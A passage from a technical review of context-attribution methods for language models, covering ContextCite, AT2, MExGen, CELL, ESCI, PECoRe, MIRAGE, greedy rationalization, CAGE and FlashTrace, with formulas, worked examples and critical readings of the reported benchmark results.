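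The scores also had other uses. When the researchers planted a malicious instruction in the context, ContextCite ranked it as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. Llama-3-8B also judged the correctness of its own answers better when given only the top-ranked sentences than when given the whole context. The idea is that if the sentences that led to a claim don't support it, the model may have misread them.

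### Learning from attention

ContextCite runs a new set of removals for every response. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2, which needs less computation because it learns once how to predict the effects of removals and reuses what it learned.

AT2 works with attention heads, the many parallel units in each layer of a transformer that each compute their own attention weights. Averaging the weights of all heads gives unreliable explanations, partly because the heads do different jobs. In a passage about an American football game, one head of Phi-3.5-mini attended to the field-goal distances that the answer mentioned, while others attended to seemingly unrelated text. AT2 therefore gives each head a coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$, where $\ell$ is the layer and $h$ the head. The score of a source $s$ is

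$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell h} \, A_{\ell h}(s)$$

Here $A_{\ell h}(s)$ is the head's attention to the source, averaged over the response tokens. Training adjusts the coefficients so that the scores predict how the log-odds of a response change when random parts of the input are removed.

Training used 2,000 examples with 32 removals each, which takes about as much compute as 64,000 passes through the model. After that, each explanation takes less than half the time of one pass. Compared with running 32 removals for every response, this approach uses less compute in total after about 2,000 explanations.

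On Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, AT2 performed about as well as ContextCite-style fitting with many removals, and better than gradients or averaged attention. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself, so a user may not need to train again for each new kind of document. However, each model needs its own coefficients, and AT2 can't explain a model whose attention weights are secret.

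### From passages to phrases

Monteiro Paes and colleagues designed MExGen for long inputs and for models that may return only text. The method first divides the input into paragraphs or sentences and scores them with the chosen scalarizer. It then splits the most important ones into phrases or words, leaves the rest whole, and scores the new mixture of units. The user can choose which parts to split, or stop at sentences.

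This saves a lot of computation when the number of runs grows with the number of units. For an article of 30 sentences with 20 words each, at 10 runs of the model per unit, scoring every word would take 6,000 runs. Scoring the sentences takes 300. Splitting the top three into five phrases each gives 27 sentences and 15 phrases, which take another 420 runs, for a total of 720. However, a decisive word in a sentence that scored low will never get its own score.

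MExGen can use several attribution methods in this scheme. C-LIME fits a linear formula as LIME does, but changes only a few units at a time, so the altered inputs stay close to the original. By contrast, ContextCite removes about half the context in each copy. Changing only a few units should give a more accurate picture of the model's behaviour on the real input, but it can miss a fact that the article repeats many times. L-SHAP, the other main option, computes approximate Shapley values from changes to a unit and its near neighbours, so it can miss repetition between distant sentences.

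In the main automated test, the researchers deleted the highest-ranked words, up to 20% of the input, and measured how far the response's score fell. The table shows the area under the resulting curve, where higher is better. The figures can be compared only within a row, because the rows use different models and scalarizers.

| Task and model | C-LIME | L-SHAP | One unit at a time | PartitionSHAP |
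|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum summaries, DistilBart | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| XSum summaries, Flan-UL2 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, DistilBart | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, Flan-UL2 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| SQuAD questions, Flan-T5-Large | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

L-SHAP matches C-LIME in the first row and beats it in the third, although Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe C-LIME as consistently the best. The advantage over PartitionSHAP is large for DistilBart and small elsewhere. For DistilBart, even removing one unit at a time comes close to C-LIME, so the gain probably comes more from the choice of units than from the sampling. All three models are small by current standards. The conference version of *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) also reports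 that MExGen's explanations are more faithful than a language model's explanations of its own output.

### Why methods group words

Grouping words saves computation, but there are other reasons to do it. Deleting a single word often leaves a broken sentence, so the score partly measures how bad grammar affects the model. The model may also be able to infer the missing word from its neighbours, as with "Khan" after "Sadiq", so that neither word seems to matter.

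MExGen uses a sentence's grammatical structure to find its phrases. *SyntaxShap* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) uses grammar to calculate the scores themselves, but explains only the next token. A parser arranges the prompt as a tree, usually with the main verb at the top, and SyntaxShap fills in the tree from the top down. In "The dog barked loudly", "barked" is at the top, "dog" and "loudly" depend on it, and "The" depends on "dog". To score "dog", the method adds it to an empty prompt, to "barked", and to "barked loudly". Ordinary Shapley values would need all eight subsets of the other three words.

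The drawback of this saving is that the scores no longer add up to the total change in the output. The benefit for faithfulness also depends on the model. Amara and colleagues kept the top-scored half of each sentence and measured how much the probabilities of the ten most likely next words changed, so lower is better. On a set of general statements, SyntaxShap scored 0.64 for Mistral 7B, ahead of LIME at 0.69 and deleting single words at 0.76. For GPT-2, deleting single words was clearly better, at 0.26 against 0.35 for SyntaxShap. The Mistral comparison is also a weak test, since even random scores beat single-word deletion, at 0.71.

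### Comparing one response with another

A foil can also be a whole response. With a single token, the softmax sums cancel and the comparison comes down to two logits. For responses that differ from the first word, one can instead subtract the two log-probabilities:

$$\log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y' \mid x)} = \sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \sum_{t} \log p(y'_t \mid x, y'_{<t})$$

The model scores each token of a response given the prompt and the earlier tokens of that same response. Suppose it completes a prompt with "New York", and the foil, or alternative response, is "Los Angeles". If removing the word "Broadway" from the prompt lowers the log-probability of "New York" from −0.5 to −2.0 and raises that of "Los Angeles" from −3.0 to −2.5, the difference between them shrinks from 2.5 to 0.5, so "Broadway" contributes 2.0 to the choice. Any removal method can use this number, but the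 reader has to write the foil, which is hard for a long answer.

*CELL your Model* (Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar, 2024) avoids this by searching for the foil. Its method, CELL, looks for a small edit to the prompt that clearly changes the model's response. The explanation is the edited prompt and the new response. In one example, Llama 3.1 gave an opposite answer to a political question when the prompt used "conservatism" instead of "right-wing conservatism".

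The user first chooses what counts as different. One option is a contradiction score from a language-inference classifier, and another is a model's estimate of which response people would prefer. CELL then blanks out pieces of the prompt, has a second model fill the gaps, runs the edited prompts and scores the responses. The simpler version tries every piece, keeps the best edit and repeats the process with the remaining pieces. For a prompt of $n$ pieces, this can take

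$$n + (n-1) + \cdots + 1 = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

runs, or 5,050 for 100 pieces. The full version works within a budget that the user sets. It starts from several edited prompts and gradually concentrates its remaining runs on the most promising ones.

Luss and colleagues compared CELL with asking a language model to write the edit. CELL's edits produced far more responses that contradicted the original, and a language model acting as judge preferred them. Such an edit is easy to verify, because anyone with access to the model can run both prompts. But it doesn't rank the rest of the prompt, and the new words, rather than the loss of the old ones, may have caused the change. If the model samples its tokens at random, two runs of the unedited prompt might also contradict each other, so a careful user would run each prompt more than once.

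### Models that reveal only their text

Many of the most widely used models are closed, so their gradients and attention, and often their probabilities, are unavailable. Methods that compare new responses still work, but they need many paid queries. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, August 2026) introduces ESCI, a method that needs no queries once training is complete.

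The first stage collects prompts and responses from the closed model. A small network learns to give genuine pairs a low score, called an energy, and mismatched pairs a high one. The mismatches include responses by people or other models, and fragments of prompts paired with fragments of the wrong responses. A second network then learns to select prompt sentences for a chosen response sentence. Its training favors short selections in which the selected sentences fit the response sentence well and the remaining ones fit it badly.

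| Method | What it needs from the model | Runs or queries |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | probabilities | 32 to 256 per explanation |
| AT2 | probabilities for training, then attention weights | about 64,000 once, then less than one |
| MExGen with C-LIME | text | for example, 10 per unit of input |
| CELL | text | a budget set by the user |
| ESCI | text | about 20,000 once, then none |

Rezaee and colleagues calculate that ESCI's total query count matches LIME's after 20 prompts, because their version of LIME uses 1,000 queries per prompt. C-LIME would need far fewer. Their prompts average about 15 sentences, so at 10 queries per sentence C-LIME would use about 150 per prompt, and ESCI would match its total only after about 133 prompts.

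To test faithfulness, the researchers had models write short biographies from lists of facts. They measured how much of a target sentence remained when the model was given only the selected facts, and subtracted how much remained when it was given only the other facts. The table gives this difference (higher is better) for Llama-3.1-8B and then Gemma-2-9B, two open models that the researchers treated as closed.

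| How the facts were chosen | Implied meaning | Similarity | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESCI | 0.11 / 0.23 | 0.02 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.20 |
| LIME, using text only | 0.13 / 0.25 | 0.30 / 0.30 | 0.42 / 0.42 |
| Matching words in the facts and the sentence | 0.06 / 0.18 | 0.24 / 0.25 | 0.73 / 0.73 |
| The model's own explanation | 0.07 / 0.29 | −0.10 / −0.07 | −0.15 / 0.01 |
| Random choice | −0.24 / −0.28 | −0.11 / −0.15 | −0.18 / −0.13 |

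ESCI clearly beats random choice, but LIME does better on every measure, and simple word matching does better on two of the three. Rezaee and colleagues attribute this to shared wording and treat implied meaning as the fairest measure. On that measure, Gemma's own explanations also did better than ESCI, which contradicts their statement that ESCI exceeds self-explanations. The remaining argument for ESCI is therefore that it takes little computation to run.

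ESCI's training may limit it further. ContextCite and AT2 learn from what happens when part of the input is missing, while ESCI learns mainly from finished pairs of prompts and responses, with an optional stage that queries the model on shortened prompts. If a prompt states a fact that the model had learned in training and would have written anyway, the sentence in the prompt still matches the one in the response. ESCI could then select a sentence that supports the response but had no influence on it.

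## Choosing which words to explain and how little input to show

A single set of scores for a whole response doesn't show which output words depended on the prompt, but scoring every output word separately took 24,950 scores in the earlier example. Several methods try to keep this detail while presenting fewer scores, by explaining only some of the output or showing only some of the input.

### Finding the words that depend on context

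*Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* (Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) introduces PECoRe, which chooses which output words to explain by finding those the model would predict differently without the context. In the paper's translation experiments, the context is the text before the current sentence, usually in both languages.

One of their examples is the French question "Sont-elles à l'hôtel?" ("Are they at the hotel?"), in which "elles" is the feminine "they". Suppose the previous sentence mentioned two sisters, "les sœurs".

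The first step runs the model over this French sentence twice, with and without the context. Without it, the model would have written "Ils sont à l'hôtel?", with the masculine pronoun. But PECoRe holds the original French words fixed in both runs, so that it can compare the predictions position by position. The best measure of the change was the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities of the whole vocabulary:

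$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_{v} P_{\text{ctx}}(v) \log \frac{P_{\text{ctx}}(v)}{P_{\text{no-ctx}}(v)}$$

Suppose that after "Sont-" the model gives "elles" a probability of 0.9 and "ils" 0.1 with the context, but 0.2 and 0.8 without it. The divergence is

$$0.9 \ln \frac{0.9}{0.2} + 0.1 \ln \frac{0.1}{0.8} \approx 1.15$$

PECoRe then selects the tokens that score at least one standard deviation above the sentence's average. If "Sont-" scores 0.30 and the remaining four tokens score between 0.01 and 0.05, the cut-off is about 0.67, and PECoRe selects only "elles".

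The second step keeps "Sont-" and checks what the model would write next without the context. Here it would write "ils", which PECoRe automatically uses as the foil. A contrastive gradient method then scores the context words by their effect on the difference between the two predictions, and a second cut-off keeps the highest-scoring words. The result is a short list of pairs, such as "sœurs" with "elles".

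PECoRe keeps the earlier output words fixed, so it skips words that depend on the context only through those earlier words. In one translation, the context led the model to translate "goods" as the masculine "biens" instead of the feminine "marchandises", so a later "taxées" became "taxés" to agree with it. PECoRe selected "biens" but not "taxés".

Sarti and colleagues tested PECoRe on 650 English–French translations in which annotators had marked the ambiguous words and the context that resolves them. KL divergence identified the ambiguous words as well as or better than measures based only on the probability of the word the model wrote. The context's total share of the attribution identified them poorly. For the second step, finding the context that resolves each word, gradient methods were more robust than attention weights, though agreement with the annotators varied widely between sentences.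 Some apparent errors were gaps in the annotation. In one dataset, annotators had marked only the gender of pronouns, but PECoRe also picked out the formal "vous", which matched the formality of the earlier French.

The tests also show why it helps to check first whether the output depends on the context. On film subtitles, the best model chose the right pronoun in 83% of cases, but it needed the context in only 58%. In the other 25%, the right answer matched the model's default, such as the masculine. A map that highlighted the noun the pronoun refers to would look plausible in all the correct cases but would be misleading in that 25%.

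PECoRe can find errors that nobody thought to test for. In a Wikipedia text, one model translated the rugby score "26-00" as "26:00", and PECoRe traced this to the time "10:00" in the previous sentence. Without the context, the model wrote just "26", so the context caused the change, but the only evidence that "10:00" was responsible comes from the attribution scores.

### From selected words to cited documents

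Many question-answering systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches for relevant documents and places them in the prompt. Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, adapted PECoRe to these systems under the name MIRAGE, with the retrieved documents as the context. MIRAGE finds the answer tokens that depend on the documents, scores the documents' tokens by their influence on each of those answer tokens, and keeps either the top three or the top 5%. Each sentence of the answer then cites every document that contains a token kept for that sentence.

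On short factual answers in five languages, these citations agreed with human judgments 83% of the time, or 87% after tuning the first cut-off on annotated examples. An 11-billion-parameter model trained to detect whether one text implies another reached 84% with machine translation into English and 68% without it.

For longer answers, Qi and colleagues compared MIRAGE with self-citation, where the model writes its own citations. Two 7-billion-parameter models answered questions from a Reddit forum, using five documents per question. The text-implication model judged the citations. Precision falls when citations are unnecessary or wrong, recall falls when sentences lack support, and F1 combines the two.

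| Model | Citation method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | self-citation | 41.4 | 24.3 | 30.6 |
| Zephyr | MIRAGE, top three | 38.3 | 46.2 | 41.9 |
| Zephyr | MIRAGE, top 5% | 44.7 | 46.5 | 45.6 |
| LLaMA 2 | self-citation | 37.9 | 19.8 | 26.0 |
| LLaMA 2 | MIRAGE, top three | 21.8 | 29.6 | 25.1 |
| LLaMA 2 | MIRAGE, top 5% | 26.2 | 29.1 | 27.6 |

MIRAGE clearly helps with Zephyr, but with LLaMA 2 it does better or worse than self-citation depending on the cut-off. Self-citation was also a weak baseline, since both models left more than half of their sentences without a citation. *Attributing Response to Context* (2025) reports a later method that needs no gradients and is about 10.7% more accurate on average than a group of baselines including MIRAGE, with roughly a quarter of MIRAGE's estimated computation. That comparison scored whole sentences of the context,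 so the researchers had to add up MIRAGE's token scores for each sentence.

All of these evaluations test whether the cited text supports the answer, while MIRAGE measures whether it influenced the answer. In one of Qi and colleagues' examples, Zephyr generated the sentence "false alarms can be prevented by entering the code on the keypad". A retrieved document about home security says that entering the code stops the siren after an accidental alarm, which is a different claim. Self-citation cited this document and MIRAGE cited nothing, which Qi and colleagues count as a success for MIRAGE.

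That judgment is right about support but looks doubtful about influence, because the shared wording suggests that Zephyr took the idea from that document and garbled it. MIRAGE leaves a sentence uncited when none of the sentence's tokens stands out from the rest of the answer, but the documents may still have affected that sentence.

### Letting the reader choose

PECoRe and MIRAGE use a statistical rule to choose which output words to explain, but a reader may want to check other words. *LAQuer* (Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2025) defines a task in which the reader marks part of a generated text and the software returns the source passages that support it. In the paper's example, an answer about labelling genetically modified food, the reader marks "They deserve to know what they are eating" and ignores the other claims in the same sentence.

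The software first rewrites the marked words so that they make sense alone, replacing "They" with "consumers". It then looks for supporting passages, either by prompting a language model to copy them out or by comparing the model's internal representations of the source and output words and picking the most similar.

To test this without real readers, Hirsch and colleagues used GPT-4o to split each generated sentence into separate facts, about 2.6 per sentence, and treated each fact as a reader's selection. They measured how many content words a reader would have to read and how often another model classified the passages as supporting the fact. The figures below are for the rewritten facts.

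| Task | Text shown to the reader | Content words | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | all source documents | 1,682 | 84.5% |
| Summaries | passages from a prompted model | 32 | 49.7% |
| Summaries | passages with similar representations | 28 | 13.1% |
| Answers | all source documents | 4,637 | 71.0% |
| Answers | passages from a prompted model | 38 | 65.4% |
| Answers | passages with similar representations | 25 | 18.0% |

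Prompting cuts the amount of text to read by a factor of 50 or more, but for summaries it leaves many of the facts unsupported. The researchers also checked a small sample by hand (20 examples per condition) and found support for only 39% of the summary facts and 60% of the answer facts. The passages often left out the broader subject. For instance, they supported the "issues" raised in a hearing but didn't show that the hearing was about the Supreme Court.

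LAQuer measures support, not influence, so it can help someone check a fact but can't help a developer find out why the model wrote it. Qi and colleagues object to the method based on internal representations on the grounds that similarity between representations doesn't capture how the model used the source. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) treats a causal link between the cited text and the answer as a basic condition for a faithful citation. In May 2026, Yu, Xing and colleagues wrote in *The Attribution Blind Spot* that the field still had no reliable way to verify that retrieved text governs what a model generates.

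An influence method can also use the reader's selection. Sarti and colleagues let Inseq users choose the start and end of the output span to attribute. A tool could take the passage that LAQuer returns, remove it from the prompt, and measure how far the probability of the selected words falls. If the probability hardly falls, the passage supports the claim, but the model didn't need it to generate those words.

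### The smallest input that gives the same word

On the input side, the simplest way to shorten a map is to show the highest-scored words and hide the rest, but nothing guarantees that the model could have made its prediction from those words. Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021), in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, start from that requirement. Their ideal explanation, or rationale, is the smallest set $S$ of earlier tokens from which the model still predicts the same token $y_t$:

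$$\min_{S} |S| \quad \text{such that} \quad \arg\max_{v}\, p(v \mid x_S) = y_t$$

Here $x_S$ is the text with only the tokens in $S$ kept. In a sentence about the Supreme Court rejecting a challenge to the death penalty, GPT-2 needs only "Supreme", "Court", "challenge" and "the" to predict "constitutionality".

Since checking every set is infeasible for a long text, greedy rationalization builds one set step by step:

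1. Start with the token just before the prediction, which a transformer always needs.
2. Try adding each of the other tokens, and keep the one that gives the target the highest probability.
3. Repeat until the target is the model's most probable next token.

This requires no gradients, only repeated runs of the model on short inputs, but it can miss the smallest set. Suppose a model continues "Grill the hot dog, add" with "mustard" and makes the following predictions from parts of that text (the numbers are invented).

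| Words kept | Probability of "mustard" | Most probable word |
|---|---|---|
| the, add | 0.02 | a |
| dog, add | 0.03 | food |
| hot, add | 0.05 | water |
| Grill, add | 0.12 | salt |
| Grill, the, add | 0.12 | salt |
| Grill, hot, add | 0.14 | salt |
| Grill, dog, add | 0.16 | salt |
| hot, dog, add | 0.50 | mustard |
| Grill, hot, dog, add | 0.55 | mustard |

The search starts with "add" and takes "Grill", the best single addition. It then takes "dog" and finally "hot", which makes "mustard" the most probable word. The rationale has four words, but "hot", "dog" and "add" would have been enough. The search missed this smaller set because "hot" and "dog" give only weak evidence until both are included, and it never goes back to drop "Grill". A final pass that tries removing each word would fix this case, though not every case.

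Greedy search seems to lose little in practice. Vafa and colleagues searched exhaustively for the smallest rationale in 40 examples where it had at most six tokens, and the greedy rationales were 1.2 times as long on average. Nobody has made this comparison for long rationales because the exhaustive search takes too long.

#### Making partial inputs meaningful

A language model trains on complete text, so its predictions from a few scattered words may be nonsense. When GPT-2 is given only the word "the" somewhere other than the first position, its top prediction for the next word is another "the". A rationale based on such predictions would partly reflect the model's failure on incomplete text.

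Vafa and colleagues fine-tune the model on texts with random words missing, until its predictions from partial text are compatible with those from the full text. Dropping each word with a probability of one half wouldn't work for GPT-2, whose inputs run to 1,024 tokens, because almost every sample would keep between 464 and 560 of them, and rationales are far shorter. Instead, they keep the full text in half of the training examples, and for the rest they draw a random length and then a random set of tokens of that size. Fine-tuning took 15 hours on one graphics processor and didn't make GPT-2 worse at predicting ordinary text. However, the rationale then describes the fine-tuned model, and the original may have relied on different words even though it was equally accurate.

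#### How short the rationales are

The main test used prompts such as one that mentions landing in Japan, continues with an irrelevant sentence about a dream, and ends with "I was staying in the capital," where GPT-2 predicts "Tokyo". For the other methods, the researchers added tokens in order of their scores until GPT-2 predicted the right word.

| Method | Tokens needed | Rationales with no word from the irrelevant sentence |
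|---|---|---|
| Greedy rationalization | 7.1 | 43% |
| Attention, averaged over all layers | 14.5 | 2% |
| Gradient norm | 22.5 | 6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 28.1 | 0% |
| Gradient times input | 38.0 | 1% |

Nearly all the rationales from every method included the key word, such as "Japan". Without fine-tuning, the greedy rationales grew to 13.1 tokens and only 30% avoided the irrelevant sentence, but they were still the shortest.

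The length comparison favours the greedy method because only that method aims for the shortest sufficient set. A more independent test used human choices on 107 story passages. For each passage, one person ranked the words by how much they helped to predict the last word, and a second person saw them one at a time until they guessed it. People needed 6 words on average. The greedy rationales had 17.9 tokens, against 48.7 for the next best method, and they overlapped most with the human choices (an F1 of 0.35 against 0.28). But when each method stopped after five tokens, averaged attention matched the human choices better. The greedy method's advantage is therefore that it reaches a sufficient set with fewer tokens, and a reader who wants only the top few words might do as well with a simpler ranking.

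*Short-Context Dominance* (2025) uses a related idea, the shortest run of recent tokens from which a model predicts the next word correctly and confidently. This run is much easier to find, since a 200-token text has only 200 candidates to check. But if the model needs one word from the beginning, the run must also include everything after it.

### What a short explanation leaves out

If ten tokens of the 100-token answer pass MIRAGE's first cut-off and each keeps the top 5% of the 200 prompt tokens, the reader sees 100 links instead of 20,000 prompt scores. It would take studies of people to show whether this helps readers understand the model better, but some of what they lose is clear from the methods themselves.

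Shrinking a rationale removes redundant evidence first. In the earlier museum example, either of two sentences was enough for the answer, so the smallest rationale contains only one of them. A reader who corrects that sentence will be surprised when the answer stays the same, because the other sentence still supports it. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that several sets may be equally small, but they look for only one.

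A rationale also leaves out evidence against the output. Greedy rationalization adds whichever word raises the target's probability most, so a word that lowers it will almost never appear. This is a problem when explaining errors. In the earlier case of the forbidden comma, the useful finding was that the instruction had too little effect, but the smallest set of words that yields a comma would probably not include that instruction. The unsigned gradient norms in PECoRe and MIRAGE can highlight such a word, but they do not show whether it raised or lowered the output's probability.

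A cut-off based on the average and standard deviation measures only whether a token stands out from the other tokens in the answer. If the documents strongly affect five of an answer's six tokens, the KL scores might be 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 0. The cut-off is then about 2.4, so no token passes, and an answer taken almost entirely from the documents gets no citation. If the scores are 0.01 and five zeros, the first token passes, although the documents had almost no effect. Sarti and colleagues used one standard deviation in their main tests and two when they looked for striking examples, but neither number has a deeper justification. MIRAGE's second cut-off may matter less, since keeping anywhere from 3% to 20% of the tokens gave similar agreement with people on the short factual answers.

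Greedy rationalization has a more principled stopping point, but it stops as soon as the target is the most probable word, regardless of how confident the model is. The full text might give "mustard" a probability of 0.95, and the search would still stop at a subset that gives it 0.55. A sufficient set also describes only the model's behaviour. *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026), which looks for the smallest set of written reasoning steps that preserves an answer, does not claim that deleting steps reveals the model's internal computation.

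Software could reduce these losses without showing the full map. It could display the KL scores alongside the selected words, so that a reader can tell a score of 2 from a score of 0.01. It could also delete the rationale from the input and run the model again. If the museum answer is still "March 2021" after the first sentence is deleted, a second search will find the other sentence. Each round requires more model runs and makes the explanation longer.

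## Tracing an answer back through a chain of reasoning

Many language models now write a chain of thought before their final answer. This reasoning can run to thousands of tokens, and the answer depends heavily on its last few lines. An attribution map of the answer therefore highlights those lines and assigns very little weight to the prompt. Limiting the map to the prompt doesn't solve this, because it still leaves out the prompt's indirect influence on the answer through the reasoning.

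Suppose a prompt has two parts, (a) "Maya has 3 boxes of 12 pencils" and (b) "She gives half of them away." The model writes one line of reasoning, g1, "Before giving any away, Maya has 36 pencils", and then answers that 18 are left. An attribution method assigns 0.8 of the influence on g1 to a and 0.2 to b. For the answer, it assigns 0.1 to a, 0.3 to b and 0.6 to g1.

On the direct scores, b matters three times as much as a. But g1 holds more than half of the credit, and most of g1 came from a. Dividing g1's share between the two parts reverses the ranking:

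$$a:\; 0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.58 \qquad b:\; 0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.42$$

In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the attribution goes to the reasoning when Qwen3-8B follows a series of variable assignments scattered through a text. As the reasoning grew longer, its share rose from about 80% to over 90%. Some of that rise is expected, since longer reasoning has more tokens to receive credit. That explanation applies less easily to their other measure, which ranks only the prompt's tokens. When the model answered directly, 26% of the relevant tokens ranked in the top tenth, but fewer than 10% did when it reasoned first. The whole comparison uses a single example, so it illustrates the problem without showing how large it usually is.

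### Adding up every path

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, turned the pencil calculation into a general method called CAGE. It works on top of any ordinary attribution method:

1. Score every generated token against all the tokens before it, including the generated ones.
2. Average these scores into sentence-to-sentence scores, which keeps the result small.
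3. Replace negative scores with zero, and rescale the scores for each generated sentence so that they add up to one.
4. For each path from a prompt sentence to the chosen output, multiply the weights along it, then add up the paths.

If $A_{ij}$ is the weight of sentence $j$ in producing sentence $i$, then $A$ holds the direct influences, $A^2$ the influences that pass through one sentence in between, and so on. The total is

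$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The series ends by itself, because a sentence can only influence later ones. With the order a, b, g1, answer, the pencil example gives

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 0.2 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0.3 & 0.6 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad Y = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 0.2 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.58 & 0.42 & 0.6 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

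The last row of $Y$ contains the scores calculated above. To explain several output sentences at once, CAGE adds their rows.

CAGE makes three simplifying assumptions, each with a drawback. The first is that influence is never negative. Walker and Ewetz drop negative scores because passing them along makes the totals unstable, as signs flip and amounts cancel. As a result, CAGE can't show that part of the prompt worked against the output. In the earlier example of the forbidden comma, it would set the instruction's score to zero.

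Second, each row sums to one, so all the credit for an output ends up on the prompt. Suppose one step of the reasoning is "The capital of Australia is Canberra", which the model mostly recalled from training. CAGE scales up whatever faint influence the prompt had on that step, so the prompt gets full credit for it.

The third assumption is that influence spreads linearly, so a step passes on credit to its sources in the same proportions regardless of which part of it a later step uses. If a step combines a price from one sentence with a date from another, and the answer uses only the date, the sentence with the price still gets its share of the credit. Walker and Ewetz present the graph as an abstraction for tracing influence and don't claim that it depicts the model's internal computation.

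The first test of CAGE used school-level maths problems, with the words "Unrelated sentence." inserted between the real sentences. The test measured coverage, the fraction of real sentences that get between half and one and a half times an equal share of the credit. In a problem with four real sentences, that range is 12.5% to 37.5% of the credit for each sentence. CAGE raised the average coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, each of which paired one of five attribution methods with one of four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters.

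The average gain was 40%, but it came mostly from methods that had scored poorly without CAGE. One method's score rose from 0.20 to 0.46, while that of Integrated Gradients on Qwen3-8B fell from 0.582 to 0.580. The measure also assumes that a good map spreads credit evenly. Adding indirect paths can even out a map, as it did for the pencils, whether or not the model used the sentences equally.

Another of their examples shows how much interpretation a graph still needs. A model received five facts and had to list three of them. It listed the second, third and fifth, and Walker and Ewetz used CAGE to explain the last two lines of the list. CAGE also attributed these lines partly to the second fact, which they take as a sign that the model kept track of what it had already listed. That may be right, but the graph would look the same if the later lines had instead depended on the first line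 for its format.

### What RISE and MAS compute

Most studies of these methods rely on two versions of the deletion test, called RISE and MAS. Both mask the prompt's highest-scored parts first, then progressively more of it, and record the model's score $f$ for the original response after each step. RISE is the average of these scores, or equivalently the area under the curve they form:

$$\text{RISE} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} f(x^{(k)})$$

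Here $x^{(k)}$ is the prompt with its $k$ highest-scored parts masked. A low value is good, because it means that the response lost its support early. MAS adds a penalty when the sizes of the attribution scores don't match the sizes of the drops:

$$\text{MAS} = \text{RISE} + \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \left| f(x^{(k)}) - r_k \right|$$

where $r_k$ is the share of the attribution that belongs to the parts still visible. (Pan and colleagues print the formula with the share already masked, which would penalize a perfect map and is presumably a slip.)

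Suppose two maps rank three sentences in the same order, but the first gives them 60%, 30% and 10% of the credit and the second gives them nearly equal shares.

| Sentences masked | Response score | Credit left, first map | Credit left, second map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Both maps have a RISE of 0.17. The first also has a MAS of 0.17, because its credit falls exactly as fast as the response score, but the second has a MAS of 0.33. RISE depends only on the ranking, while MAS also depends on the proportions.

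Both measures share the general weaknesses of deletion tests. Studies also differ in whether they mask tokens or sentences and in how they scale the response score, so results are comparable only within one set of experiments.

In all 120 comparisons that Walker and Ewetz ran across three datasets, CAGE had a lower (better) average RISE and MAS than the corresponding direct scores. The average improvement was between 11% and 16%, although some differences were as small as 0.185 against 0.184. Each comparison uses the same underlying attribution method with and without the paths, so this is good evidence that the paths help.

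The evidence for rescaling each row is weaker. On 100 questions for Qwen3-8B, omitting the rescaling worsened RISE from 0.186 to 0.212 when the underlying method masked sentences, but slightly improved it, from 0.351 to 0.346, when the method used attention and gradients. The second result contradicts the paper's claim that relaxing the assumptions consistently makes the results worse.

### Explaining a whole span in one pass

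Computing the table of scores is the slow part of CAGE, because the underlying method has to explain every generated token separately. Pan and colleagues estimate that Integrated Gradients can take over ten hours for a single 5,000-token output. Their method, FlashTrace, explains a whole span of tokens at once.

It builds on the approach behind ALTI-Logit. If $y$ is the list of numbers that the transformer keeps at the position to explain and $z$ is one earlier token's contribution to it, the token's score is

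$$\max\big(0,\; \lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert y - z \rVert_1\big)$$

The score is how much the list's size would fall without the contribution. For $y = (3, 1)$ and $z = (2, 0)$, the size falls from 4 to 2, so the score is 2.

To explain many positions, FlashTrace first adds up their lists and then scores each token's contribution to the sum. This saves work because attention multiplies a token's contribution $v_j$ by a single number, the attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$, for each position $i$ that reads it:

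$$\sum_{i} \alpha_{ij} v_j = v_j \sum_{i} \alpha_{ij}$$

If three answer tokens attend to a prompt token with weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, the program adds them to get 0.8 and does the slow vector calculation once instead of three times. Contributions pointing in opposite directions could cancel in the sum. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this risk but report no harm from it.

FlashTrace then works backwards. The first pass explains the answer and gives some of the credit to the reasoning. A second pass explains the reasoning, with each of its tokens weighted by the credit it has just received. If $w^{(0)}$ and $w^{(1)}$ are the prompt's scores from the two passes, and $\rho_0$ is the share of the first pass that went to the reasoning, the result is

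$$w = w^{(0)} + \rho_0\, w^{(1)}$$

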